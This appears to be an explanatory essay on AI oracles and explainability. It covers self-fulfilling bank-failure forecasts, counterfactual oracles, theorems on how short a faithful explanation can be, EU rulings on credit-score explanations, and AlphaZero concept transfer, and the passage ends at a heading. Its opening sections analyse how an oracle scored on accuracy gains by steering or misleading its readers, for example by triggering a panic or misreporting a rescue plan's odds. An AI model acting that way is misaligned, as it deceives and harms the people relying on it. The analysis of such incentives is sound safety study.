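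Leaving the choice of forecast to the oracle's training does not make the choice neutral. Forecasters are often scored by squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the bank fails, 0 if it survives). If forecasts don't influence the outcome, an honest forecast gives the lowest expected error. For an accurate forecast p, the expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at 5%, 0.222 at 33.3% and 0.09 at 90%. Of these three, an oracle trained to minimize the error would publish 5%, but only because 5% happens to be closer to certainty than 90% is. If the true chance were 15% among calm customers and 95% in a panic, the errors would be 0.1275 and 0.0475, and the oracle would score better by setting off the panic. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a forecaster scored this way always prefers either the lowest or the highest fixed point to any in between.

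The oracle may also give an inaccurate forecast because it scores better. Suppose f(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p, so that 70% is the only accurate forecast, with an expected error of 0.21. If the oracle publishes 100%, the true chance rises to 85%, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.15. Oesterheld and colleagues found that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is at or near certainty. They suggest training methods that treat the true chance as given while adjusting the forecast. These methods lead to accurate forecasts, but the starting point of the training then determines which accurate forecast the oracle gives, as it did for the newspaper.

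*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a Scientist AI without regard to the effects of its answers. Separate code then chooses among accurate forecasts using explicit, audited criteria. If no forecast is accurate, the code can pick the one with the smallest mismatch. For the contrarian public, that forecast is 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points. The choice still involves a value judgement, but other people can inspect it because the criteria are written down.

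### Answering conditionally

The oracle could avoid choosing by supplying f itself, as a table showing the chance of failure for each number the newspaper might print. A regulator could read the table in private and decide what to announce. Someone accountable would then make the choice, but the oracle would no longer be forecasting how likely the bank is to fail. Printing the whole table would not solve the problem, because f describes reactions to a single number. Customers might react differently to a table showing that 5% and 90% would each be correct if printed alone.

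Boeken and colleagues recommend conditioning the forecast on what people do. The oracle might give a 2% chance of failure if less than a tenth of deposits leave this week, and a 95% chance if more than a third leave. These conditional forecasts stay true however people react to them, as long as they affect the bank only through withdrawals. The method even works for the contrarian public, since the bank is certain to survive with a government guarantee and certain to fail without one. But it doesn't tell worried depositors whether the others will withdraw, which is what they most want to know.

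Conditional answers are also hard to check, because only one of the conditions comes about. Suppose officials must choose between two rescue plans and will adopt the one with the higher forecast of success. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. If the oracle reports both honestly, the officials adopt A, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for A and still reports 25% for B, they adopt B, and the error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast for A is never tested, because A is never tried. Boeken and colleagues show that rewarding the oracle for how well the officials' decision turns out removes the incentive to mislead them into the worse plan, but someone must first specify what counts as a good result.

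### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Once the outcome is known, an automated checker rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle receives no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if the answer stayed hidden, and it gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

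Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the network's forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the design did not reward the network for finding it. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

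This is often what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we hope its predictions will be self-defeating. "If nobody acts, the dam will fail tonight" is useful because the residents can then leave. But if the bank's chance of failure would be 50% with no forecast, the counterfactual oracle reports 50%, and publishing that figure raises the true chance to 69%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who has read it knows that its assumption of no forecast is false.

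The design also has practical drawbacks. People must sometimes go without an answer, and they must not then put the same question to a second oracle. If they did, the first oracle might predict a world in which they had read the second one's forecast. An automated checker must also be able to settle the questions.

### Telling only one person

A forecast has less influence if fewer people hear it. If the oracle tells only one customer with a small savings account, the chance of failure hardly changes, and the accurate answer is close to what it would have been without the forecast. But if that customer is a fund that holds a third of the deposits, its withdrawal alone could bring down the bank. Some forecasts affect the outcome even if only the person asking hears them. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each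 be accurate if given. Investors read the answer too, but it also affects how hard she works, so keeping it from them would not remove the effect.

Keeping the forecast secret also means that a depositor who has it can withdraw first, leaving less money for those who don't. If the forecast leaks, it becomes a public prediction, but with a number the oracle chose for a private audience.

### Giving a range

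Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range chosen by a fixed rule. In the simplest version, the oracle starts with the chance of failure if it gives no answer, applies f repeatedly until the result settles, and reports everything between the start and the end. If the chance without an answer is 30%, and applying f gives 26%, then 18%, then 5%, where it settles, the oracle reports "5% to 30%". The true chance will lie within that range as long as the public's reaction to a range is never more extreme than its reactions to the individual numbers in it.

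This makes the answer less precise, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the chance without an answer is 40%, applying f leads up to 90%, and the oracle reports "40% to 90%", even though a forecast of 5% would have kept depositors calm. Heitzig also offers a rule that covers every accurate forecast, but for this bank it gives "5% to 90%", which is of very little use to depositors. Someone still has to choose between the two rules, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision", but they can choose before knowing which banks it will affect.

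## A refused loan: how short an accurate explanation can be

When a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the applicant needs an explanation short enough to read and accurate enough to rely on. She seldom needs a complete account of how the software behaves. Some researchers use mathematics to argue that no explanation of a complicated system can be both short and accurate, but their arguments concern complete accounts.

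### Two facts out of a hundred

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a lender whose neural network uses 100 facts about each applicant to approve or refuse a loan. The network combines the facts using weights, numbers that determine how much each fact counts. A list of all 100 facts and their weights would be accurate but of little use to a refused applicant. The lender could instead name the two most important facts, say a missed payment and a large credit card debt. The applicant could follow that explanation, but it would leave out 98 facts that also contributed, and a network that used only those two might have approved her.

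Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He claims that some decisions of superintelligent systems will be unexplainable, even in principle. The claim does not cover every AI, since a program that plays noughts and crosses is simple enough to explain completely. The loan is only a small-scale illustration. He also claims that people could not understand some accurate explanations, which is a claim about the reader's abilities.

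Yampolskiy thinks giving the explanation to a second AI would not help. The second system could copy the first one's network, but it would then have the same trouble explaining the decision to a person. He adds that people have this limitation too, since most cannot say how they recognize a face.

That comparison makes his standard look too strict. A human loan officer can't give a fully accurate account of what happened in her brain either, so by his standard hardly any human decision has ever been explained. Yet customers can tell a loan officer's good explanations from her bad ones.

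### Counting the short strings

In his main argument, Yampolskiy compares explanation to lossless compression, which shrinks a file so that a program can restore it exactly. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. We can write any model and its input data as one string of bits. Every decision might have a short and complete explanation if every such string had a shorter lossless version, but we can show by counting that not every string can have one.

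There are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty string. Each shorter string can stand for only one original, so at least one of the eight has no shorter version. The same is true at any length, because there are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones.

So far this guarantees only one string that nobody can shorten, but few strings can be shortened by much. To save at least 10 bits, a string needs a version of at most N − 10 bits, and there are only 2ᴺ⁻⁹ − 1 of those. Since there are 2ᴺ strings in total, slightly fewer than 1 in 512 can save 10 bits, which is only a little more than one letter of ordinary text. Fewer than one in a million can save 21 bits.

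The strings that can be compressed have a pattern. For example, "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This is tiny for the repeated "01" string, but about two million bits for a typical record of two million coin tosses.

The counting argument is correct, but it does not settle the question about the loan. It treats all strings alike, and nearly all strings are patternless. A trained network is not a typical string, because its designers chose its structure and its weights reflect regularities in past loans. It may have a much shorter description, but counting cannot establish whether it does. The argument also concerns a lossless summary of the model, which would let the applicant work out the bank's decisions about everyone else, when she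 asked only about her own.

Yampolskiy considers limiting the system to decisions it can explain briefly. He rejects this because the system would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, which could make it less safe. A lender might still accept the restriction. If a simple model predicts repayment nearly as well as a complicated one, the bank loses a little money and its customers get reasons they can check.

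### Four conditions that cannot all hold

A later theorem connects the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the system's task, which the counting argument does not do. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four of these conditions:

1. The environment is complex, so no short program can produce the right outputs from the inputs.
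2. The system performs well.
3. People can interpret the explanation.
4. The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behavior.

The proof needs each condition stated exactly. Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system gives to output y after receiving input x. The perplexity is 1/Q(y|x), where y is the right output. If the system gives the right output a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing blindly among eight possibilities, and the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity is 3 bits. Lower numbers are better, and a perfect system would have a perplexity of 1 and a logarithm of 0.

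They measure the complexity of the environment by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output y from the input x. An explanation is completely faithful if some fixed program can read it and calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Without this requirement, one could number all possible AI systems and offer "system 4,017" as an explanation, which would identify the system without describing it.

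Let |e| be the number of characters in the explanation and L the largest number of bits that any character needs, which is 7 for plain English text. The theorem is then:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

Here E is the average over the inputs and right outputs that occur in the environment, X and Y are those inputs and outputs, and c is a constant that is the same for every AI system. The system's average log perplexity plus the average length of its explanations, with a small correction, must be at least the average complexity of the right outputs, to within a constant. If the outputs are very complex, either the system performs badly, with high perplexity, or its explanations are long.

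This is true because the explanation can be used to send the right output to somebody who already has the input. The sender first transmits the explanation, from which the receiver calculates how likely each output is. The sender then transmits a code for the right output, using short codes for likely outputs and long ones for unlikely outputs. The code takes about −log Q(y|x) bits, so an output with a probability of 1/2 needs about one bit and an output with a probability of 1/8 needs about three. Together, the two messages work as a program for producing the output from the input, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The correction, 2 log(L|e| + 1), covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation stops and the code begins.

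As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for the right reply to some question takes 7,000 bits, and a chatbot's log perplexity for that reply is 1,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs about 5,975 bits, or 850 characters. For a worse chatbot, with a log perplexity of 4,000 bits, the minimum is only about 425 characters. The worse chatbot may have a shorter explanation because it has learned less that needs explaining.

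### Why length stands in for understanding

Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation interpretable, and Suzuki and Wang avoid the dispute by considering only length. Shortness doesn't guarantee that people will understand an explanation, but it is necessary, because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. Showing that one necessary condition must fail is enough to prove that something is impossible.

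Their clearest illustration is an AI model whose developer has published the code and all the weights. These files are a completely faithful explanation, since anyone can run them and reproduce the model's behavior. A small language model with a billion weights takes up 16 billion bits in a standard format. Someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so finishing would take four years. Memorizing the weights would be even less realistic, since the record for reciting the digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

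A long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, like the million repetitions of "01". Suzuki and Wang argue that any such text has a short equivalent, the program that prints it. So if the theorem rules out every short explanation, it also rules out long regular ones.

This reply works, but the theorem doesn't determine what length is too long. An explanation of 850 characters is one paragraph, and a determined reader can manage a book. The length also depends on what the reader already has, because the constant c depends on the program that interprets the explanation. "The same as last month's model, but with the threshold raised by 20 points" is short and exact for an auditor who has last month's model on her computer. Somebody without the old model would need a description of the full model.

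### What the theorem requires of a loan decision

Suzuki and Wang state their inequality for one input at a time, so it can be applied to a single refused loan. The complexity of an output can never be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the output and print it. The lender's output is a yes or a no, which takes one bit, so the complexity on the right-hand side is small and the inequality allows a very short explanation.

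One such explanation is "It is certain to refuse her." If the software always gives the same answer to the same application, this sentence gives the exact probability of each output for this applicant, so it is completely faithful in Suzuki and Wang's sense. It gives no reason for the refusal, because complete faithfulness requires an explanation to reproduce a system's behavior, not to explain why the system behaves that way. However, they point out that the values inside the system can be counted as part of its output, and the theorem then applies to its inner workings too.

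Under the theorem, an explanation that covers every applicant may have to be much longer. We can treat a million applications as a single input, and the list of who repaid and who defaulted as a single output. If that list is very complex, a model that predicts it well needs a long description. But only the complexity that the model predicts counts towards the length. If repayment were as random as a coin toss, the list would be extremely complex, but a model that always answered "50%" would have an equally high log perplexity. Its description would take one line. Suzuki and Wang show that complexity and log perplexity do not always cancel out like this.

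It is hard to find out whether they do in a particular case, because nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program can write good text. Their evidence, which is suggestive, is that computers wrote poorly until large language models arrived. A similar hypothesis about lending is more doubtful. Long before banks had neural networks, they used scorecards that fit on a page or two. If a scorecard predicts repayment almost as well as a neural network, a complete explanation of a good lending model could be quite short.

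For systems in complex environments, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of the system's behavior that matter for its use. They add that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. They also mention the option of accepting worse performance from a simpler model that people can explain in full. They did not work out how unfaithful a short explanation has to be, which is an important gap because an incomplete explanation may be entirely true or badly misleading.

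### A short explanation that is exact

Suppose a bank's software adds up points, and the bank lends to anybody with at least 600. Everyone starts with 300 points. Each year of on-time payments adds 25, and each €100 of credit card debt takes away 2. Another 98 facts add or subtract points. The applicant has four years of on-time payments, which add 100 points, and €3,000 of card debt, which takes away 60. The other 98 facts add 240 in total. Her score is 300 + 100 − 60 + 240 = 580, so the bank refuses her.

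The bank can now tell her that one more year of on-time payments would have added 25 points, bringing her score to 605, and that €1,000 less card debt would have brought it to exactly 600. Both statements are exactly true, although neither mentions the other 98 facts. Those facts contribute the same 240 points to her real score and to each imagined one, so they cancel out when we subtract one score from the other.

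This is a contrastive explanation of why the bank refused her rather than approving her. Explanations like this, which describe a change that would have led to a different result, are also called counterfactual explanations. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them for automated decisions in 2017. Suzuki and Wang list them among the methods that describe only part of a system's behavior, so the theorem does not rule them out. They also meet James Woodward's standard for a genuine explanation, because they show what would have changed the outcome.

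Yampolskiy seems to mistake an omission for an error. "We refused you only because of your payment record" would be false, since 99 other facts affected the score. But "One more year of on-time payments would have been enough" can be true even though they all mattered. This explanation leaves out a great deal, but the applicant can rely on what it includes.

### When the short explanation fails

The example is easy because the score is linear, so each fact adds or subtracts its points regardless of the others. In a neural network, the effect of one fact usually depends on the rest. Suppose an extra year of on-time payments adds 25 points for people with less than €4,000 of card debt but only 5 points for everyone else. The applicant owes €3,000, so the bank's statement is true of her today. If she puts a €2,000 car repair on the card, the extra year will add only 5 points, but the bank's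 explanation doesn't mention that the effect depends on her debt.

The bank can still make an exact statement about a nonlinear model, provided it adds "if everything else stays the same". It can check the statement by rerunning the model with one input changed, however complicated the model is. But it cannot safely generalize the result or combine it with another. Two changes that would each add 15 points alone might add only 15 together, so an applicant with 580 points would still miss the threshold.

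Even with a linear score, everything else rarely stays the same. By the time the applicant has made another year of payments, she will be a year older, her income may have changed, and the bank may have replaced its model. The bank's statement is exact about what the software would have done with a slightly different application, but it is much weaker as a promise about next year.

Another difficulty is that many different changes could have led to an approval. One hundred facts make 4,950 pairs, and if any number of facts can change at once, there are far more combinations than anyone could read. Suppose an address across the river would have added 30 points. "You would have got the loan if you had lived across the river" is then as true as the statement about on-time payments. A bank that mentions only the payments tells the applicant something accurate and useful but leaves out a fact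 that might matter legally.

Accuracy alone cannot determine which explanation to give, just as it could not determine which of the bank's three accurate forecasts to publish. The choice depends on what the applicant wants to do. If she plans to apply again, she needs to hear about something she can change, so "if you were ten years younger" is no use to her. If she suspects discrimination, she may most need to know the facts she cannot change.

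An oracle AI could explain the refusal better than a printed letter because the applicant could ask further questions. She could ask whether a different address would have changed the result, or a different age, and each answer could be short and exact. But she would still have to think of the right questions. If the model penalizes an odd combination of five facts that nobody suspects, she could ask many sensible questions without finding it.

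### Parents, children and control

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), the host Lucas Perry raised a different objection. He said that parents always simplify when they explain their decisions to children. These explanations lose information, but that need not cause harm if the parents care about the child's wellbeing. Perhaps people could live with simplified explanations from a much more intelligent AI in the same way.

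Yampolskiy agreed that people could let a far wiser adviser make their decisions, but said that "you just surrendered control to this other agent". He also accepted that leaving out one minor factor might not matter when the two sides are nearly equal in intelligence. As the gap widens, he argued, the explanation covers less and less of the decision.

Perry is right that a simplified explanation can be harmless. But the child is safe because the parents are kind, and the explanation does not show the child that they are. That is a serious weakness if the adviser is a machine whose goals nobody has been able to confirm. People are formally free to ignore an oracle AI, but if they cannot judge its reasons, ignoring it may be as risky as obeying it.

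The loan applicant is in a better position than the child, even though she does not understand the whole model. She can apply to another bank, or complain to a regulator who can run the software to check whether an extra year of payments adds 25 points. Much of her control comes from these checks, which don't require a complete explanation. Yampolskiy's reply is stronger when no independent person or system can do the checking.

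### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much of an automated decision a company must explain. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. It did so because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

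CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the authority ordered the company to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It lost in 2019, when a federal court found that its explanation did not enable CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

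The company supplied nothing more after losing. CK asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to act, but the city decided that the company had already done enough. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
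- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company was telling the truth. She had reason to check, because according to the information the company had given her, her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

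In February 2025 the judges ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The company has to give it in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company has to explain the calculation however complex it is.

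The judges based this on the explanation's purpose. The GDPR allows people to give their views on a fully automated decision and to contest it, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons. The complete account that Yampolskiy and Suzuki and Wang have in mind would fail that standard even if the company provided it.

The court also said that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is not a general endorsement, because the decision is left to the Vienna court. CK must also be able to understand which of her data the company used, so a single sentence about on-time payments might not satisfy the law by itself.

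The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful as well as readable, so a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. If the real assessment differed from the score that the company reported to CK, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

CK cannot verify all this alone, and the ruling does not require her to. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. An Austrian law generally refused access when a trade secret was at risk, but the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

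An official with access to experts can therefore examine the long account while the applicant receives a short one. This seems a sensible response to the limits that Suzuki and Wang describe, but it depends on the official examining the account properly. In CK's case, the city of Vienna was satisfied with an explanation that a court had already found inadequate.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organization that uses the system must give this explanation, which in a loan case means the bank. The right applies even when a person makes the final decision using the AI's output, whereas the GDPR right covers only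 fully automated decisions. The AI Act right is limited to systems the Act lists as high-risk, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force. This amendment postponed the main rules for credit scoring and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, but it did not change Article 86 or the Act's general starting date. The right has therefore formally existed since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and without them it is unclear whether any lender's software falls under Article 86. The most natural reading is that the right will have little practical effect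 before December 2027.

It may take longer than that to reach many borrowers. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that kept its old scoring software could avoid the new duty for years. Until the duty applies, applicants refused by software will depend mainly on the GDPR right that CK established. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation after the AI amendment became law.

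## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Someone refused a loan can understand an explanation about missed payments because she already knows what a missed payment is. An AI system far more capable than people might reach its answers through ideas that nobody has. Yampolskiy argues that no person could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of some of such a system's decisions, and he calls this incomprehensibility. This claim is separate from his compression argument, which concerns how short an explanation can be.

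Chess offers a way to test part of this claim, because computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. In a study published in 2025, four grandmasters tried to learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess.

### Could an explanation be beyond everyone?

Yampolskiy compares people listening to a superintelligent machine to a five-year-old hearing DNA explained, and says the gap might be even larger. He adds that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory while a machine might hold a trillion, and that some ideas may require an IQ above 250, which nobody has ever scored.

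The point about IQ is weak, because an IQ score compares people and does not measure how hard an idea is. Limited memory is a more serious obstacle, but people get around it with pencil and paper. The five-year-old will also be able to learn about DNA in ten years.

Yampolskiy suggests that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct. In his example, a chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. The opponent gets 11 replies before the end, so if there are three possible replies each time, the proof must cover 3¹¹ = 177,147 sequences of moves. Few players would go through them all, but a good player might quickly see that the sacrifice removes the only piece guarding the king. Yampolskiy would not count this as comprehension, since he requires complete understanding and sees "a huge difference between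 understanding something and almost understanding it". Yet the player could use the idea in other games, which is a large part of what understanding usually means.

The philosopher Colin McGinn had given a more exact version of the claim thirty years earlier, without mentioning machines, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. A rat may be unable to grasp some things that a monkey can, and a monkey some things that a person can. Monkeys presumably cannot form the idea of an electron, for example, even though electrons exist. McGinn sees no guarantee that human minds are open to every true theory.

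A mind may recognize a problem without being able to form the ideas that would solve it. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It might wonder about the physical world, but it would stay puzzled because it could never think of atoms. He believes people are in the same position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain it, but looking inward reveals only conscious states, not how they depend on the brain. If McGinn is right, an oracle AI might know the correct theory of consciousness but be unable to teach it to anyone.

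Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn needs the very strong conclusion that human minds cannot represent the answer at all. People may be able to represent an answer even if they find it unnatural or unsatisfying. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics with great success although many of them find it deeply counterintuitive. An oracle's explanation might likewise let people make correct predictions and answer new questions even if it never feels natural.

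### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn's. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers". According to DYEL's *Universal explainers*, this means that any human mind, given enough time and the right knowledge, can in principle understand any explanation that another human mind can. People differ in speed, memory and inclination, but not in this capacity.

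That version only compares people with one another. Fourmilab's review of the book gives a bolder one, in which people can in principle explain everything, either by guessing and criticizing their guesses or by building the tools they need. Tools help with the objection that human senses are limited, since physicists have built instruments that detect neutrinos, which people cannot sense. But the review's list of tools includes computers and perhaps "intellectually transcendent" descendants. Yampolskiy could accept this bolder version if it counts explanations that a machine or descendant understands but present-day people cannot follow.

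In a 2022 interview with Deutsch, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that 21% to 24% of Americans fell into the lowest level of a national literacy survey. People at that level could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's license. The host asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch can answer that they would need more time, different knowledge or more interest, so the figure does not refute him. But he could give the same answer whenever anybody fails to understand something, which makes his claim hard to test. McGinn's claim has a similar problem, because a theory that nobody understands today may become clear to somebody next year. An experiment can at least measure what people learn in a few hours.

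### Looking for ideas inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a search procedure tries out possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) detected many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although it was not trained on human games. So AlphaZero and human players share much of their chess knowledge.

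In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for knowledge that people lack. They had reason to think such knowledge existed. In 2016 AlphaGo, a related program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised him and the commentators, and players still discuss it.

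When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, up to 16,384 in the layers the researchers studied. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the continuation AlphaZero judged best with worse ones from the same search. They looked for weights that gave the best continuation a higher score at every step, while keeping most weights at zero.

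As an invented example, suppose a layer has only three numbers. The best continuation produces (4, 7, 2) and then (1, 8, 5), while a worse one produces (6, 3, 2) and then (1, 4, 9). The weights (0, 1, 0) meet the requirement because they give the best continuation scores of 7 and 8 and the worse one 3 and 4. The weights (1, 0, 0) fail at the first step, where 4 is less than 6. The successful weights measure something that the better plan has more of, but they don't show what it is in chess terms. For good plans that work by preventing something, the researchers looked for a lower score instead.

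To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. A player with that lead should score about 61% of the points in a match.

### Choosing what to teach

The search produced many concepts that people already knew or that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore checked whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others.

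For comparison, the researchers trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. With examples of the right concept, a student needed 50 passes through a small set of positions to reach a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to their rule for choosing a student that did not already know the concept, so a candidate could drop out for reasons unrelated to how hard it was to learn. The figure therefore does not show that AlphaZero could not teach 97.6% of its ideas.

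The researchers next checked whether the remaining concepts were new to people. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and compared the activity produced by AlphaZero's games with that produced by grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857. The human games lacked the extra directions much as a flat map lacks height. The map can show which town a balloon is above, but not how high it is flying. A concept counted as new if the directions in AlphaZero's games always reproduced it more accurately than those in human games.

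This novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and about 17 would pass both. The novelty test is only a comparison, so a concept could pass even if human games contained much of it. A pattern may also be rare in human games simply because nobody has thought of it yet, in which case a good player might understand it at once.

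### Why move the queen away?

In chess notation, columns are lettered a to h from White's left, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. In one of the resulting puzzles, Black's king is weakly defended on f8, and White's queen and rooks, the strongest attacking pieces, are in position to attack the king. Most players would continue with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. A grandmaster chose this move too, according to the 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

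AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's back row on the left side of the board. The plan is to regroup the other pieces on that side as well. This is slow, relieves the pressure on Black's king and lets Black prepare a defense, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

If someone asks why AlphaZero played Qc1 rather than Rxh5, "because only Qc1 keeps the advantage" is a correct contrastive explanation, but it won't help a player recognize the next position that calls for a similar plan. The researchers describe the underlying concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. The label would not help much either, since a player couldn't tell from it when to make these maneuvers.

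Another puzzle has a clearer explanation. The grandmaster chose a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6. The detour takes White an extra move, but the pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players count as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White stands better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. This difference explains the detour, much as a missing year of on-time payments explained the refused loan.

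### Before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions, from the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with no concept given to more than one player, so the study covered 13 concepts in all. It had three phases:

1. The players tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's best continuations.
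3. They tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or gave them an explanation in words. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A correct move based on wrong reasoning counted as a mistake.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
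|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept behind the bishop's detour, the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

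The players' comments suggest that the ideas were new and difficult. They described moves as "something new" and "not natural", and one found the positions very complicated. After seeing a solution, a player called the idea very nice but hard to spot.

### How much four players can prove

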